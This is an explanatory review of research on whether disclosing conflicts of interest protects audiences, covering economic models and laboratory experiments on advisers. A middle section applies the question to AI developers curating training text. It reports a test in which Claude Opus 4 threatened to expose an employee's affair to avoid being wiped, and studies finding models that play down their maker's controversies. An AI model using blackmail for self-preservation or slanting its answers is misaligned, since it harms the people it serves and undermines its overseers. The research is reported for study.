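# Does disclosing bias and conflicts of interest protect audiences?

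## What disclosure is supposed to do, and the case of an assistant trained on curated text

Disclosure means telling an audience about a source's interests, its biases, what it is or how it was made, and leaving them to take that into account. Many professions rely on it. Physicians name the companies that fund their research, stock analysts on television state their ties to the firms they recommend, and US accounting firms must reveal what a client pays them and for which services. The makers of AI systems now face the same demand. Researchers have been testing for more than twenty years whether disclosure leaves audiences better protected, and the results are less encouraging than its popularity would suggest.

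Most disclosure rules respond to conflicts of interest, where an adviser's own interest competes with the duty to advise well. Cain's doctoral dissertation at Carnegie Mellon University, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, lists some ordinary examples: the mechanic who recommends a costly repair, the physician who orders an expensive test, and the estate agent who warns that a house is in great demand.

Suppose a financial adviser earns a 5% commission when clients buy one fund and nothing when they buy a cheaper one. The adviser suggests that a client with $50,000 put $30,000 into the first fund, but would have suggested $10,000 without the commission. If the advice leans this way from client to client, the extra $20,000 is its slant, the systematic difference between what a source says and what it would say without the interest in question. The adviser may sincerely believe that $30,000 is the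 right amount, since Cain points to research suggesting that such bias comes more often from unconscious motives than from deliberate deceit. Disclosure means telling the client "I earn 5% on this fund", and is meant to bring the amount the client invests closer to $10,000. It protects an audience if it brings their beliefs or decisions closer to what they would have been with unslanted advice.

Disclosure is attractive partly because it is easy to adopt. The journalist James Surowiecki, whom Cain quotes, said it is popular because "it requires no substantive change". Less than a month before the energy company Enron went bankrupt in 2001, 11 of the 16 analysts who followed it still rated its stock a buy, and Enron had paid investment banks $323 million in fees over the preceding fifteen years. A few lawsuits and settlements followed, but by Cain's account the main policy response was more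 disclosure. Defenders of disclosure argue that it narrows the gap between people who know and people who don't. The US senator Philip Hart went further in 1975, arguing that disclosure is enough in politics because voters can judge for themselves whether a conflict swayed an official.

Cain sets out three conditions that must hold if disclosure is to work:

1. The audience can estimate whether the interest has influenced the advice, and by how much.
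2. The audience can correct for that influence.
3. The disclosure does no harm of its own, or at least none that the audience leaves uncorrected.

The client in the example already struggles with the estimate, because "I earn 5%" reveals the direction of the slant but not its size, which depends on how tempting this adviser finds 5% and how seriously they take professional norms. Personal loyalty also makes the estimate harder. Cain cites research in which many patients accepted that conflicts of interest might affect doctors in general, but few could imagine their own doctor being affected.

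Even a good estimate may not produce a good correction, because it is hard to ignore a number once you have heard it. In a demonstration that Cain describes, people added 400 to the last three digits of their phone number, treated the sum as a year, and then guessed when Attila the Hun was defeated in Europe. People with higher numbers tended to guess later years. The adviser's $30,000 can influence the client in the same way. Disclosure can also create new harms. An adviser may give more biased advice once the client has had fair warning, as advisers did in Cain's coin-jar experiment, and a client may take the admission as a sign of honesty and trust the adviser more.

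### How to tell whether a disclosure worked

Studies of disclosure measure different things, and "it worked" can mean any of them. Five outcomes cover nearly all of the research:

1. Noticing: the client sees or hears the statement about the commission.
2. Understanding: the client can explain what it means, for instance that the adviser earns more if the client buys this fund.
3. Trust: the client's opinion of the adviser's honesty or competence changes.
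4. Reliance: the recommendation moves the client's choice more, or less, than it otherwise would.
5. A better belief or decision: the client's investment ends up closer to $10,000.

The order roughly follows a model of how people process warnings that the psychologist Michael Wogalter presented at a workshop of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency that polices deceptive advertising. According to *Putting Disclosures to the Test* (2016), the FTC staff's summary of that workshop, people have to notice a disclosure, then understand it, then get past what they already believe before it can affect what they do. A disclosure can fail at any of these steps. In one study from the workshop, 80% of participants reported reading at least half of the risk statement in an advertisement for an allergy drug, but eye-tracking showed that most had not read it. Many had assumed that it contained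 nothing new or that the risk was low. People can also misunderstand a notice they see. Some shoppers, for example, wrongly conclude that a food with a "low sodium" icon is also low in fat. One speaker said that a common error in disclosure testing is to assume that a person who saw or clicked on a notice understood it.

The difference between relying less on advice and making a better decision matters even more when judging the evidence, because studies often report a fall in trust or reliance as a success. Suppose the client hears about the commission and puts nothing into the first fund. The client has stopped relying on the advice but is still $10,000 away from the best choice. If the adviser was honest and had recommended $10,000, the warning has made the client worse off. Giving advice less weight after a warning is called discounting. Correction is harder because it requires knowing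 the direction and size of the slant and adjusting for both.

### How developers change what models read about AI

The same questions arise for AI assistants, though a different kind of influence lies behind their advice. An assistant such as Claude or ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. In pretraining, developers train the model on an enormous body of text, mostly from the web, adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its predictions. They measure this text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In post-training, they train the model further on example conversations and on judgements about which of two answers is better, which teaches it to respond to requests.

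Pretraining text includes a lot of writing about AI, such as news, research papers, essays on how AI might go wrong, and decades of science fiction. Some researchers suspect that models learn from this material how an AI behaves. If the AIs in the text lie and resist being switched off, a model that has to answer as "an AI assistant" may do the same. This hypothesis is called self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that goes against what developers and users intend.

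Developers can respond by filtering out text about AI or by adding synthetic documents, which are articles, papers and stories that they have another language model write. Text about AI that a developer has filtered, added or rebalanced to shape how a model behaves can be called curated AI portrayals.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the hypothesis by training four models that differed only in the text about AI in their training data. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and was trained on about 550 billion tokens. One model was trained on ordinary web text. For another, the researchers removed every document flagged by a list of keywords, about 9% of the pretraining text. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, which showed AIs behaving badly for one model and well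 for the other.

The test consisted of short scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its own successor can make it loyal either to the developers' stated goals or, secretly, to the AI's own. The table gives the share of scenarios in which each model chose the misaligned action, before and after post-training. For the last column, each model was also told that it is a "helpful, honest, and harmless" assistant.

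| Text about AI in training | Before post-training | After post-training | After, with the "harmless" instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 35% | 34% |
| Filtered | 31% | 31% | 28% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 27% | 21% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 13% | 9% |

Adding good examples did far more than removing bad ones, and most of that gain survived post-training, while the advantage of filtering shrank to a few percentage points. The researchers had written the synthetic documents around the test scenarios, which might have made the test too easy. But on a second set of questions, for which they wrote no documents, the rate before post-training still fell from 40% to 6%. Unexpectedly, the model in the third row, which had read extra stories of bad AIs, came out of post-training better behaved than the one trained on ordinary text, so the effect is not as simple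 as good stories making good models. These were also weak models making simple choices in written scenarios. Random answers to a two-option question would score 50%, and the ordinary model started at 45%.

The documents themselves give some idea of what users might be missing. The keyword list flagged pages about killer robots, but also any page that mentioned OpenAI, Anthropic or large language models. The flagged documents included a news report on a public discussion of military AI ethics at Carnegie Mellon and an essay on six types of AI that ethical developers should avoid. One of the added documents is an invented news story, with a San Francisco dateline, about a fictional laboratory's AI that chose to make its own reasoning easier for humans to check.

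Tice and colleagues experimented with small research models. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, applies a version of their method to its products. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe work that began with an embarrassing result from a test in which the model handles email for a fictional organisation. The messages reveal that an employee named Kyle is about to wipe the system and is having an affair. Earlier Claude models often threatened to expose the affair. Anthropic's shorter public account, *Teaching Claude why*, reports that one of them, Claude Opus 4, did so up to 96% of the time.

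Kutasov and colleagues trace the behaviour largely to pretraining. Their safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat, so in an unfamiliar setting the model fell back on patterns of AI behaviour learned in pretraining, many of which they think came from science fiction. They therefore trained models on two kinds of synthetic text. One discussed Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should think and behave, in blog posts, academic papers or podcast transcripts. The other consisted of stories about AIs that act admirably, often explaining the character's reasons. With a large set of both, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a separate run, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

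Fiction had much less effect for Tice and colleagues, who tried, among other things, public-domain novels such as *Huckleberry Finn* rewritten to include a kind AI companion. Their models may have been too small to generalize from the stories, or the stories may have shown too little of the AI's decisions. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not know exactly what makes such stories work.

According to Anthropic, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test. Synthetic documents explain only part of this result, since the company also changed several other things and trained Haiku 4.5 directly on scenarios resembling the test. But the documents are now a standard part of how it trains Claude. The company's instructions for writing them call for a range of tones, including documents that criticise the constitution, but require any words quoted from Claude or another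 real AI model to conform to the constitution.

### The question for users

People also ask these assistants whether AI could escape human control, whether a proposed AI law is sensible, and whether to retrain for another job because of AI. The developer sells the product under discussion and has also chosen some of the text the assistant was trained on. It may have chosen that text for a reason most users would support, such as keeping the assistant from blackmailing people, but the choice can still slant the assistant's answers. Would users be better protected if the developer told them about this selection? Such a notice would go beyond the general summaries of training data that some laws already require.

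Neither set of experiments answers this, because both measured what models do in test scenarios, not what they tell users about AI risk. A model's actions can change while what it says stays much the same. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, trained a model on synthetic documents about a fictional charter for dispatching trading ships, then fine-tuned it on examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 2% of the fine-tuning examples with ones that favoured profit cut this to 13%, but in conversation the model still endorsed the charter about as often as before. A change in what a model does is therefore poor evidence about what it says, and presumably the reverse is also true.

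Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control over the future. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models gave answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. Among 1,321 AI researchers who had answered the same question, the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%. Kauk thinks the models' answers probably reflect their training data and developers' alignment choices, but the study did not compare models trained with and without curated text.

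Language models show signs of slant on related subjects. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) changed only the title in a job description, from an ordinary one to an AI-related one, and the salary that models predicted rose by about 10%. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026), a preregistered study of 21 models from seven AI companies, used 206 negative news stories about those companies and found that some models play down their own maker's controversies. The pattern appeared only in statistics over many answers, so a user could not have detected it in a single conversation. No one has shown that either finding is connected to curated portrayals of AI, but both bear on how hard Cain's first condition is to meet.

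The client of the adviser on a 5% commission at least knows which way the commission might bias the advice, but with curated text even the direction is unclear. Training on thousands of documents about trustworthy AIs might make an assistant's answers about AI risk more optimistic. But the documents that Tice and colleagues added often describe deception or power-seeking that the AI considered and rejected, and a model trained on them might be more likely to discuss such dangers. Finding out would require comparing how models that differ only in their curated text answer questions about AI risk. Tice and colleagues have released such models, but they tested what an AI would do and did not test how it rates the dangers of AI.

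## What theory says a warned listener should do

A client can use a disclosure to estimate an adviser's bias and subtract it. If the adviser's figures run 10 too high, the client takes off 10. But an adviser who expects this can add another 10 first. Economists have worked out what happens when both sides are perfectly rational.

### Advice from someone whose bias is known

The standard model comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). An adviser knows some number t, such as the share of a client's savings that belongs in a certain fund. A listener who does not know t must choose an action a. In the simplest version, t is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The listener wants a to equal t and loses (a − t)². The adviser wants a to equal t + b, where b is a fixed bias, and loses (a − t − b)². Both know b. The adviser can send any message, true or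 false, without penalty, which economists call cheap talk.

Take b = 0.1. If the listener believed exact figures, the adviser would report t + 0.1. A listener who knows this subtracts 0.1, so the adviser reports t + 0.2, and so on. No exact figure stays credible, but a vague statement can. Suppose the adviser says only "low" or "high", with the boundary between them at c. On hearing "low", the listener chooses the middle of the low range, c/2, and on hearing "high", the middle of the high range, (1 + c)/2. The adviser will respect the boundary only if, when t is exactly c, both answers are equally attractive. The adviser's ideal action, c + b, must then lie halfway between the listener's two actions:

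c + b = ½ [c/2 + (1 + c)/2], which gives c = ½ − 2b = 0.3.

The listener therefore chooses 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". At t = 0.3, the adviser prefers 0.4, which is 0.25 from both choices.

The adviser cannot convey more detail at this level of bias. *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT course slides (Wolitzky, 2024), gives the general equation for the boundaries, which implies that each range must be longer than the one below it by 4b. With b = 0.1, three ranges would have to be longer than 0, 0.4 and 0.8, which add up to more than 1. In general, the adviser can send N distinguishable messages only if 2N(N − 1)b is below 1. A bias of 0.01 allows up to seven messages, and a bias of 0.25 or more allows only one, which is the same as no advice. The adviser in the earlier example wanted $20,000 more in the fund than was best, out of savings of $50,000. That is a bias of 0.4, so under this model's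 assumptions a rational client would ignore the recommendation.

With b = 0.1, the listener should still listen. The expected squared error is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031, compared with 1/12, or about 0.083, without advice. The adviser doesn't mislead the listener on average, because the listener's errors above and below the truth cancel out. But the conflict makes the advice less detailed, which hurts the adviser too. Wolitzky shows that the adviser's expected loss equals the listener's plus b², or about 0.041 here. An adviser who could credibly promise to tell the exact truth would lose only 0.01.

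A gullible listener who took every figure at face value would also do better. They would always end up 0.1 too high, for a squared error of 0.01, a third of the rational, fully informed listener's. So in this model, knowing about a modest bias hurts the listener, because it stops the adviser from giving precise answers.

All this assumes that the adviser cares somewhat about the truth. Sobel (2007) points out in his lecture slides, *Cheap Talk*, that talk conveys nothing when the adviser wants the same action whatever the facts are. A salesperson who only wants the largest possible sale is in that position.

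### Why a hidden bias can leave both sides better off

*The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) cites Crawford and Sobel for the view that disclosure would probably work if everyone were perfectly rational and informed. Crawford and Sobel's model does not establish this, because its listener knows the speaker's bias from the start, which leaves no case without disclosure to compare with. Cain had already noted this gap in his dissertation.

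In *When mandatory disclosure hurts*, Li and Madarász (2008) found that in many situations both the adviser and the listener do better when the adviser's bias stays hidden.

A change to the example shows how this can happen. Suppose the adviser is equally likely to have a bias of +0.1 or −0.1, and the listener knows only that. If the adviser must disclose which it is, the listener's expected squared error is 0.031, as before. Without disclosure, the adviser can name an exact figure. A report of 0.5 comes either from an adviser who knows that t is 0.4 and wants a higher action, or from one who knows that t is 0.6 and wants a lower one. These are equally likely, so the listener's best choice is 0.5. The adviser gets exactly the action he or she wanted and has no reason to exaggerate. (This needs a small adjustment near the ends of the scale, where the adviser never reports below 0.1 or above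 0.9.) The listener's expected squared error falls to about 0.009, and the adviser's expected loss falls from 0.041 to about 0.003.

The effect is weaker when every possible bias points the same way. Then, as Li and Madarász explain, hiding the bias lets the more biased adviser communicate more precisely. If b is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.2, then with disclosure the boundary between "low" and "high" is 0.3 for the less biased adviser and 0.1 for the more biased one, who says "high" nine times out of ten and so conveys very little. Without disclosure, the boundaries are about 0.25 and 0.15. The listener learns less from the first adviser and more from the second, and the average squared error falls slightly, from 0.046 to 0.044.

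This result depends on the bias being fairly small and on advisers being able to lie without penalty. Li and Liu (2022), in *Mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest*, study advisers who may stay silent but cannot lie, such as a solar-panel salesperson who would face heavy penalties for false statements. Here disclosure usually helps by pressing an informed adviser to speak, because a listener who knows which way the adviser leans can guess what silence is hiding. It can do harm when the adviser is silent because they know nothing. Suppose the adviser has an upward bias of 0.1 and knows t only half the time. If upward and downward biases are equally likely and the bias is hidden, a listener who hears nothing chooses 0.50. After disclosure, the listener suspects that the adviser is concealing a low figure and chooses 0.48, which is a mistake if the adviser knows nothing. Li and Liu conclude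 that disclosure hurts when the bias is small and advisers are often uninformed, and helps otherwise. In this example, disclosure raises the expected squared error by only 0.0002.

There is also some experimental evidence on the other side. In *Biased recommendations from biased and unbiased experts*, Chung and Harbaugh (2019) found that biased experts lied more when decision makers were unsure whether the expert was biased.

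A regulator also cannot count on advisers to reveal their biases without enforcement. In *Communicating Bias*, Bhattacharjee, Ghosh and Shekhar (2024) add a stage in which advisers may announce their bias before giving advice. With a single adviser, they find no equilibrium in which a truthful announcement is followed by informative advice, but truthful announcements become possible when two advisers compete to be hired.

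These models make it hard to claim that disclosure must help a rational audience. They are less useful for predicting what a real client will do after hearing "I earn 5% on this fund". The client does not know b and, rather than solving for an equilibrium, will probably do something much simpler, such as taking the advice a bit less seriously.

### Why discounting is not the same as correcting

Suppose a homeowner asks a builder how likely a renovation is to run over budget. The builder would say 30% if he had no stake in the job, but he wants the job and says 20%. People usually move part of the way from their own view towards advice, and the fraction they move is the weight they give it. The homeowner normally gives a builder's advice a weight of 0.6, but only 0.3 after a warning that the builder has an interest in the job. This example assumes the builder's answer stays the same after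 the warning, although real advisers may exaggerate more to offset the lower weight they expect (strategic exaggeration) or feel freer to mislead people who have been warned (moral licensing).

The table covers two homeowners, one who initially puts the risk at 40% and one who initially puts it at 10%. The first row gives the right result for each.

| Advice and weight | Own view 40% | Own view 10% |
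|---|---|---|
| Unslanted answer (30%), usual weight | 34% | 22% |
| Slanted answer (20%), usual weight | 28% | 16% |
| Slanted answer (20%), weight after warning | 34% | 13% |
| Unslanted answer (30%), weight after warning | 37% | 16% |

The warning leads the first homeowner to exactly the right answer and moves the second further from it. Both discount the advice in the same way, but discounting pulls people back towards what they already thought, and the second homeowner had underestimated the risk to begin with. With these numbers, the warning helps people whose initial estimate is between 20% and 60% and harms everyone else.

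Correction would work for both homeowners. Each would add 10 points to the builder's answer and then give the result the usual weight, and they would arrive at 34% and 22%, respectively. But they cannot learn that the correction should be 10 points from a warning that mentions only the builder's interest.

If the builder was honest, the warning moves the first homeowner from 34% to 37% and the second from 22% to 16%. Whether a general warning is worth giving therefore depends partly on how many of the advisers it covers are slanted.

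The example also shows how a study could mislead. Without a warning, each homeowner is 6 points from the right result. With a warning, one gets the right result and the other misses by 9 points, so the average error falls to 4.5. A researcher who looked only at the average would report an improvement, although one homeowner is worse off. The homeowners also end up further apart, by 21 points instead of 12. Cain expected this too, because people who rely less on an adviser rely more on their own information, and their estimates vary more when that information is poor.

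### Too little adjustment, or too much

Halving the weight on advice is a large response, and several lines of psychological research suggest that most people will not manage it. The best known concerns anchoring, the effect behind the phone numbers and Attila. People seem to start from a number they have just heard and stop adjusting too soon. Experience does not prevent this. In a study that Cain cites, changing a house's listing price shifted professional estate agents' appraisals, though agents are supposed to go by things like location, size and condition.

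An experiment with mock jurors comes closer to disclosure, since everyone knows which side a plaintiff's lawyer is on. The median award was $15 million when the lawyer suggested damages of $15 million to $50 million, and $50 million when the lawyer suggested $50 million to $150 million. The judge had told the jurors that lawyers' recommendations are not evidence. Some of this influence may have been reasonable, because people with no idea what an injury is worth could treat the lawyer's figure as a rough upper limit. But the anchor also influenced the estate agents, who had plenty of other information.

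Discredited evidence also continues to influence people. Cain describes research in which people formed a belief from evidence, then learned that the evidence was worthless, but only partly gave up the belief. If the same is true of advice, a client who hears a recommendation before learning about the commission may never fully return to their original view.

According to Cain, most people think of a conflict of interest as a temptation to lie, so they are likely to ask whether the adviser seems honest. If the adviser does, there seems to be nothing to correct, even though the bias may be unconscious. Loewenstein and colleagues argue that to discount advice properly, people need some idea of how a given interest changes what advisers recommend, and that those who have none may simply ignore the disclosure.

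Consumer research suggests that a warned listener could instead become too sceptical. In 1994 Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed the persuasion knowledge model, named for what people learn over their lives about how others try to influence them and how to cope with it. Once people recognise a persuasion attempt, they interpret it differently, so that a shop assistant's compliment on a jacket becomes a sales technique. A disclosure that prompts this recognition should make people more sceptical, and they may dismiss sound advice along with slanted advice. But Friestad and Wright did not think that people always resist persuasion. In their account people use persuasion knowledge to pursue their own goals, so a customer who recognises the sales technique may still want the jacket.

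Cain considered a version of this idea, that people might guard more carefully against someone trying to manipulate them than against a random number, but the evidence he gathered gives it little support. Opening offers in a negotiation pull the final price towards them even though each side knows why the other chose its figure. When Cain and a colleague told people that a suggested number came from someone trying to mislead them, the warning made no detectable difference. This evidence is about numerical estimates, though, and persuasion knowledge may have more effect on what people think of the source, so the client could come to distrust the adviser and still put close to $30,000 into the fund.

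## Laboratory experiments on advisers: does disclosure make advice worse?

A client can respond sensibly to a warning and still end up worse off if the adviser responds to it too. In 2005, Cain and his colleagues George Loewenstein and Don Moore published an experiment that measured both responses. Much of the later laboratory work builds on it or challenges it.

### The coin jars

The researchers recruited 147 students at Carnegie Mellon and made each one either an adviser or an estimator. Over six rounds, estimators guessed the value of six jars of coins, seeing each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away. Advisers could examine each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. They wrote a suggested value on a form, and the experimenter shuffled the forms and gave one to each estimator. Estimators earned $5 for a guess within 50 cents of the true value, less as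 the error grew, and nothing if they were off by more than $5.

One group of advisers earned money on the same scale, so they wanted the estimator to be right. The other advisers earned more the further the estimator overshot, up to $5.50 for a guess more than $5 too high. For half of these conflicted advisers, the estimator could read in large bold type, just below the advice, that the adviser's pay depended on how high the estimate was. The form omitted this line for the other half. Every adviser also wrote down a private estimate and earned a bonus if it was accurate, so the researchers could compare what advisers recommended with what they believed.

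The jars were worth $18.16 on average. The table gives averages per jar, as Cain reports them.

| | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Estimator's error, in either direction | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
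| Adviser's pay | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Advisers with a hidden conflict suggested values $3.32 above their private estimates, compared with $7.10 above when the conflict was disclosed. These figures differ slightly from the gaps in the table because some answers were missing. The researchers had already dropped two suggestions from one adviser in the disclosure group, who valued one jar at a cent and another at $4,000.

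Estimators seemed to discount the advice more after the warning. The gap between the advice and their guesses grew from $5.17 to $7.64, although that increase could be due to chance. But the advice had risen by $4, so the extra discount was too small to offset the rise. Estimators' errors grew by about $1.55, their pay fell by about a fifth and advisers' pay rose by about a quarter. The change in errors was clearly statistically significant, but the two changes in pay fell just short of the usual threshold.

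Surprisingly, the guesses after disclosure averaged $18.14, almost exactly the true value (third row of the table). People tend to underestimate jars of coins, so inflated advice pushed estimators in the right direction. Estimators who were told of the conflict still did worse because their individual guesses were more scattered. When the conflict was hidden, the inflated advice also offset the tendency to underestimate, and errors were no larger than those of estimators whose advisers had no conflict. Cain therefore also scored the guesses against what unconflicted advisers privately thought the jars were worth. By that measure, the average error was $3.41 without a conflict, $4.52 with a hidden one and $6.20 with a disclosed one.

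Experience did not help either. From the fourth round on, everyone learned each jar's value after the guess. Estimators averaged $1.35 in those rounds, down from $1.64 in the first three, while advisers earned slightly more. Neither change was significant, and three rounds gave participants little time to learn.

### House prices

A second experiment, the main study in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011), fixed the problem with the jars. In it, 261 people estimated, or advised on, the sale prices of four houses near the Carnegie Mellon campus that had sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000. Estimators had a photograph, a map and basic facts such as the number of bedrooms. Advisers also had tax assessments and the prices of comparable homes. Each estimator kept the same adviser for all four rounds, which gave advisers a reason to protect their reputation.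 Advisers had to copy out the disclosure by hand so that estimators would be unlikely to miss it.

The advice followed the same pattern. Unconflicted advisers suggested about $204,500 on average, advisers with a hidden conflict $236,138, and advisers with a disclosed conflict $255,394. Estimators discounted the advice significantly more after disclosure. Discounting helped their accuracy here, but not enough to offset the worse advice. Their pay fell significantly, from $1.37 to $0.87 a house. Their average guess rose from about $221,000 to about $230,000, though that rise could be due to chance. Advisers who disclosed that they had no conflict gave much the same advice as those who disclosed nothing.

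The effect on advisers has held up better than the effect on estimators. FORRT's *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one repeat of the 2011 work, by Sunita Sah in 2019, and codes it as successful. As in the original, advice was more biased with disclosure, but Sah found little or no sign that estimators guessed higher, discounted advice more or were less accurate. A drop in estimators' earnings appeared only when Sah pooled the repeat with the original.

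### Strategic exaggeration and moral licensing

Strategic exaggeration and moral licensing could each explain why disclosure made the advice worse. Suppose an adviser wants an estimator to guess $23 for an $18 jar, expects the estimator to subtract $2 from the advice, and so writes $25. With strategic exaggeration, the adviser expects the estimator to subtract $5 after disclosure and writes $28. With moral licensing, the adviser was already tempted to write $28 and feels less bad about doing so once the estimator knows about the conflict of interest. The adviser writes $28 in both cases, so the coin-jar and house-price results can't be used to distinguish them.

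Loewenstein and colleagues acknowledge that strategic exaggeration is puzzling on its own, because a purely selfish adviser who gains from a higher figure should exaggerate as much as possible even without disclosure. Such an adviser might hold back for fear that the estimator will dismiss an absurd figure, but a warned estimator is more likely to dismiss it, which is a reason for the adviser to be more cautious.

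Two smaller studies in the 2011 paper examined the explanations separately. In the first, most of the advisers who changed their advice after disclosure made it more biased, but a smaller group made it less biased because they expected warned estimators to discount obvious exaggeration. Loewenstein and colleagues call this second response strategic restraint. In the other study, people judged it less unethical to mislead someone with biased advice after a disclosure. Loewenstein and colleagues regard this as strong evidence for moral licensing, though the study measured what people find acceptable, not what they do when giving advice.

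Ismayilov and Potters (2013), in *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps*, found that deceptive advice was as common with disclosure as without. To distinguish strategic from moral reasons for changing advice, they asked advisers how they expected decision makers to react. Advisers did not expect disclosure to change decision makers' reactions much, and they found deception no more acceptable after disclosure.

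Moral licensing also fits awkwardly with the wider research it is named after. Donnelly (2024), in *Moral Licensing*, a set of slides on a project to repeat many of that field's studies, uses the standard definition, in which people who have done something good then behave worse than people who have not. For instance, someone who has just shown that they are not prejudiced may then act on a stereotype. But the advisers in the coin-jar experiment had done nothing good, since the researchers had arranged the disclosure. Any licence they felt to give worse advice probably came from believing that an estimator who had been warned could look after themselves.

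### Advisers who can refuse the conflict

In the coin-jar and house-price experiments, advisers could not turn down the payment that created the conflict, but many real advisers can avoid such a conflict. For example, a doctor can decline to meet drug companies' sales representatives, and an AI developer can decide not to curate its training text. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) tested whether having this choice changes the effect of disclosure.

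The researchers first reproduced the earlier result with a simpler task. Advisers saw a grid of 900 dots and learned that exactly 409 were filled in. Estimators saw only nine of the dots and earned $5 if their guess was within 10 of the true number. The adviser earned $5 if the guess was too high and $10 if it was too high by 100 or more. Advisers overstated the number by 29 on average when this conflict was hidden and by 92 when they had to disclose it. Estimators who saw the disclosure trusted the advice less, but their guesses were 100 too high on average, compared with 14 when the conflict was hidden.

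The researchers then repeated the task with 101 new pairs and let advisers choose between two pay schemes. One paid $5 if the estimator was accurate, which removed the conflict of interest, and the other paid $10 if the estimator guessed at least 100 too high.

| | No disclosure | Mandatory disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Advisers who accepted the conflict | 63% | 33% |
| Average overstatement in the advice | 62 dots | 8 dots |
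| Estimators within 10 dots of the truth | 14% | 35% |
| Estimators' average pay | $0.71 | $1.73 |

Disclosure protected estimators here mainly by changing which payment advisers chose, and this protection did not depend on estimators working out how to adjust. Advisers who refused the conflict earned less on average ($1.79) than those who accepted it ($3.33), and three-quarters of those who refused gave an ethical reason.

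Advisers who accepted the conflict did not give significantly worse advice when they had to disclose it. Sah and Loewenstein suggest that disclosure may give people moral licence only when they could not have avoided the conflict, since someone who chose it finds it harder to feel honest. But only 17 advisers accepted a conflict they would have to disclose, too few to say much about how disclosure affected them.

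A third experiment, with 248 university alumni as advisers, added a group who could choose whether to disclose. In that group, 23% accepted the conflict of interest, compared with 16% under mandatory disclosure and 39% with no disclosure. Voluntary disclosure may have worked this well because the researchers told estimators whenever an adviser chose not to disclose. Outside a laboratory, few clients would notice that a disclosure was missing.

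Refusing the conflict was also the only way for these advisers to have nothing to disclose. Cain argues that real advisers may instead arrange their affairs to avoid the technical conditions that trigger a disclosure rule, even if this leaves them somewhat worse off. For example, a consultant who must disclose payments from a company could ask the company to pay a relative's firm.

### Ratings, repeat business and punishment

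Advisers who want repeat business may hesitate to exaggerate. Deck and Tracy's *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) tested this by adding star ratings to the coin-jar task. Advisers saw photographs of two jars, A and B, and estimated the value of each. Clients chose between two advisers by their average ratings, read the chosen adviser's estimates and picked a jar. They then learned its value, got a rough indication of the other jar's value, and gave the adviser one to five stars. Advisers earned 75 cents for each client who chose them and another 50 cents if that client picked jar A.

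The same jar could appear as jar A in one round and jar B in another, which made it possible to detect bias without knowing what advisers believed. Advisers gave a jar about the same value in either position when clients did not know about the 50-cent bonus, but valued it 52 cents higher as jar A than as jar B when clients did know. So ratings were enough to keep advisers honest when the bonus was undisclosed, and disclosing it introduced a bias. Clients did not punish this bias, since average ratings were nearly the same in both versions, at 3.4 and 3.5 stars.

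The bias was small, about 3% of a typical jar's value, and there were only 18 advisers in each version. The statistical significance of the bias varied with the method of analysis. Deck and Tracy caution that the conflict of interest was modest, because advisers made most of their money from being chosen. With a larger bonus, advisers might have given biased advice despite the ratings, even without disclosure.

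In two earlier experiments, by contrast, disclosure reduced advisers' bias. Cain and Banker (2020) describe and criticise both in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* Christopher Koch and Carsten Schmidt gave advisers a very narrow range for the true value, so they knew it almost exactly. They also gave clients feedback after each round and let advisers build reputations. Bryan Church and Xi Kuang let clients punish advisers. If a client chose to start the sanction, the system automatically penalised any adviser whose advice had fallen outside the true range.

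Repeated dealings alone do not explain these results. In the house-price experiment, estimators also kept the same adviser and received feedback, but disclosure still made the advice worse. That experiment had only four rounds, however, and people learned the true prices only before the last two.

### What people expect of a doctor or a financial adviser

The experiments with jars and dots gave advisers no professional code to follow. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, argues that this matters because disclosing a conflict reminds advisers how people in their position are supposed to behave. The reminder makes advice worse when advisers are expected to look after themselves, and better when they are expected to put the client first.

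In a series of studies with real money at stake, Sah asked ordinary research participants to play advisers. Disclosure tended to increase bias when they gave financial advice and to reduce it when they gave medical advice. Sah also tested professional financial and medical advisers, and for them disclosure typically reduced bias. Real financial advisers therefore may not respond to disclosure as the students in the coin-jar experiment did.

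Cain and Banker object that in some of Sah's studies the medical and financial settings differed in more than their norms. The medical advisers knew that one option was clearly better for the patient, while the financial advisers could more easily claim that they had meant well. The medical advisers may have behaved better simply because they had no excuse for recommending the worse option. Sah also ran versions in which neither group had an excuse, and Cain and Banker accept that disclosure combined with medical norms reduced lying in those. But they deny that we can learn much from this about doctors whose bias is unintentional.

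### Does disclosure work only on obvious liars?

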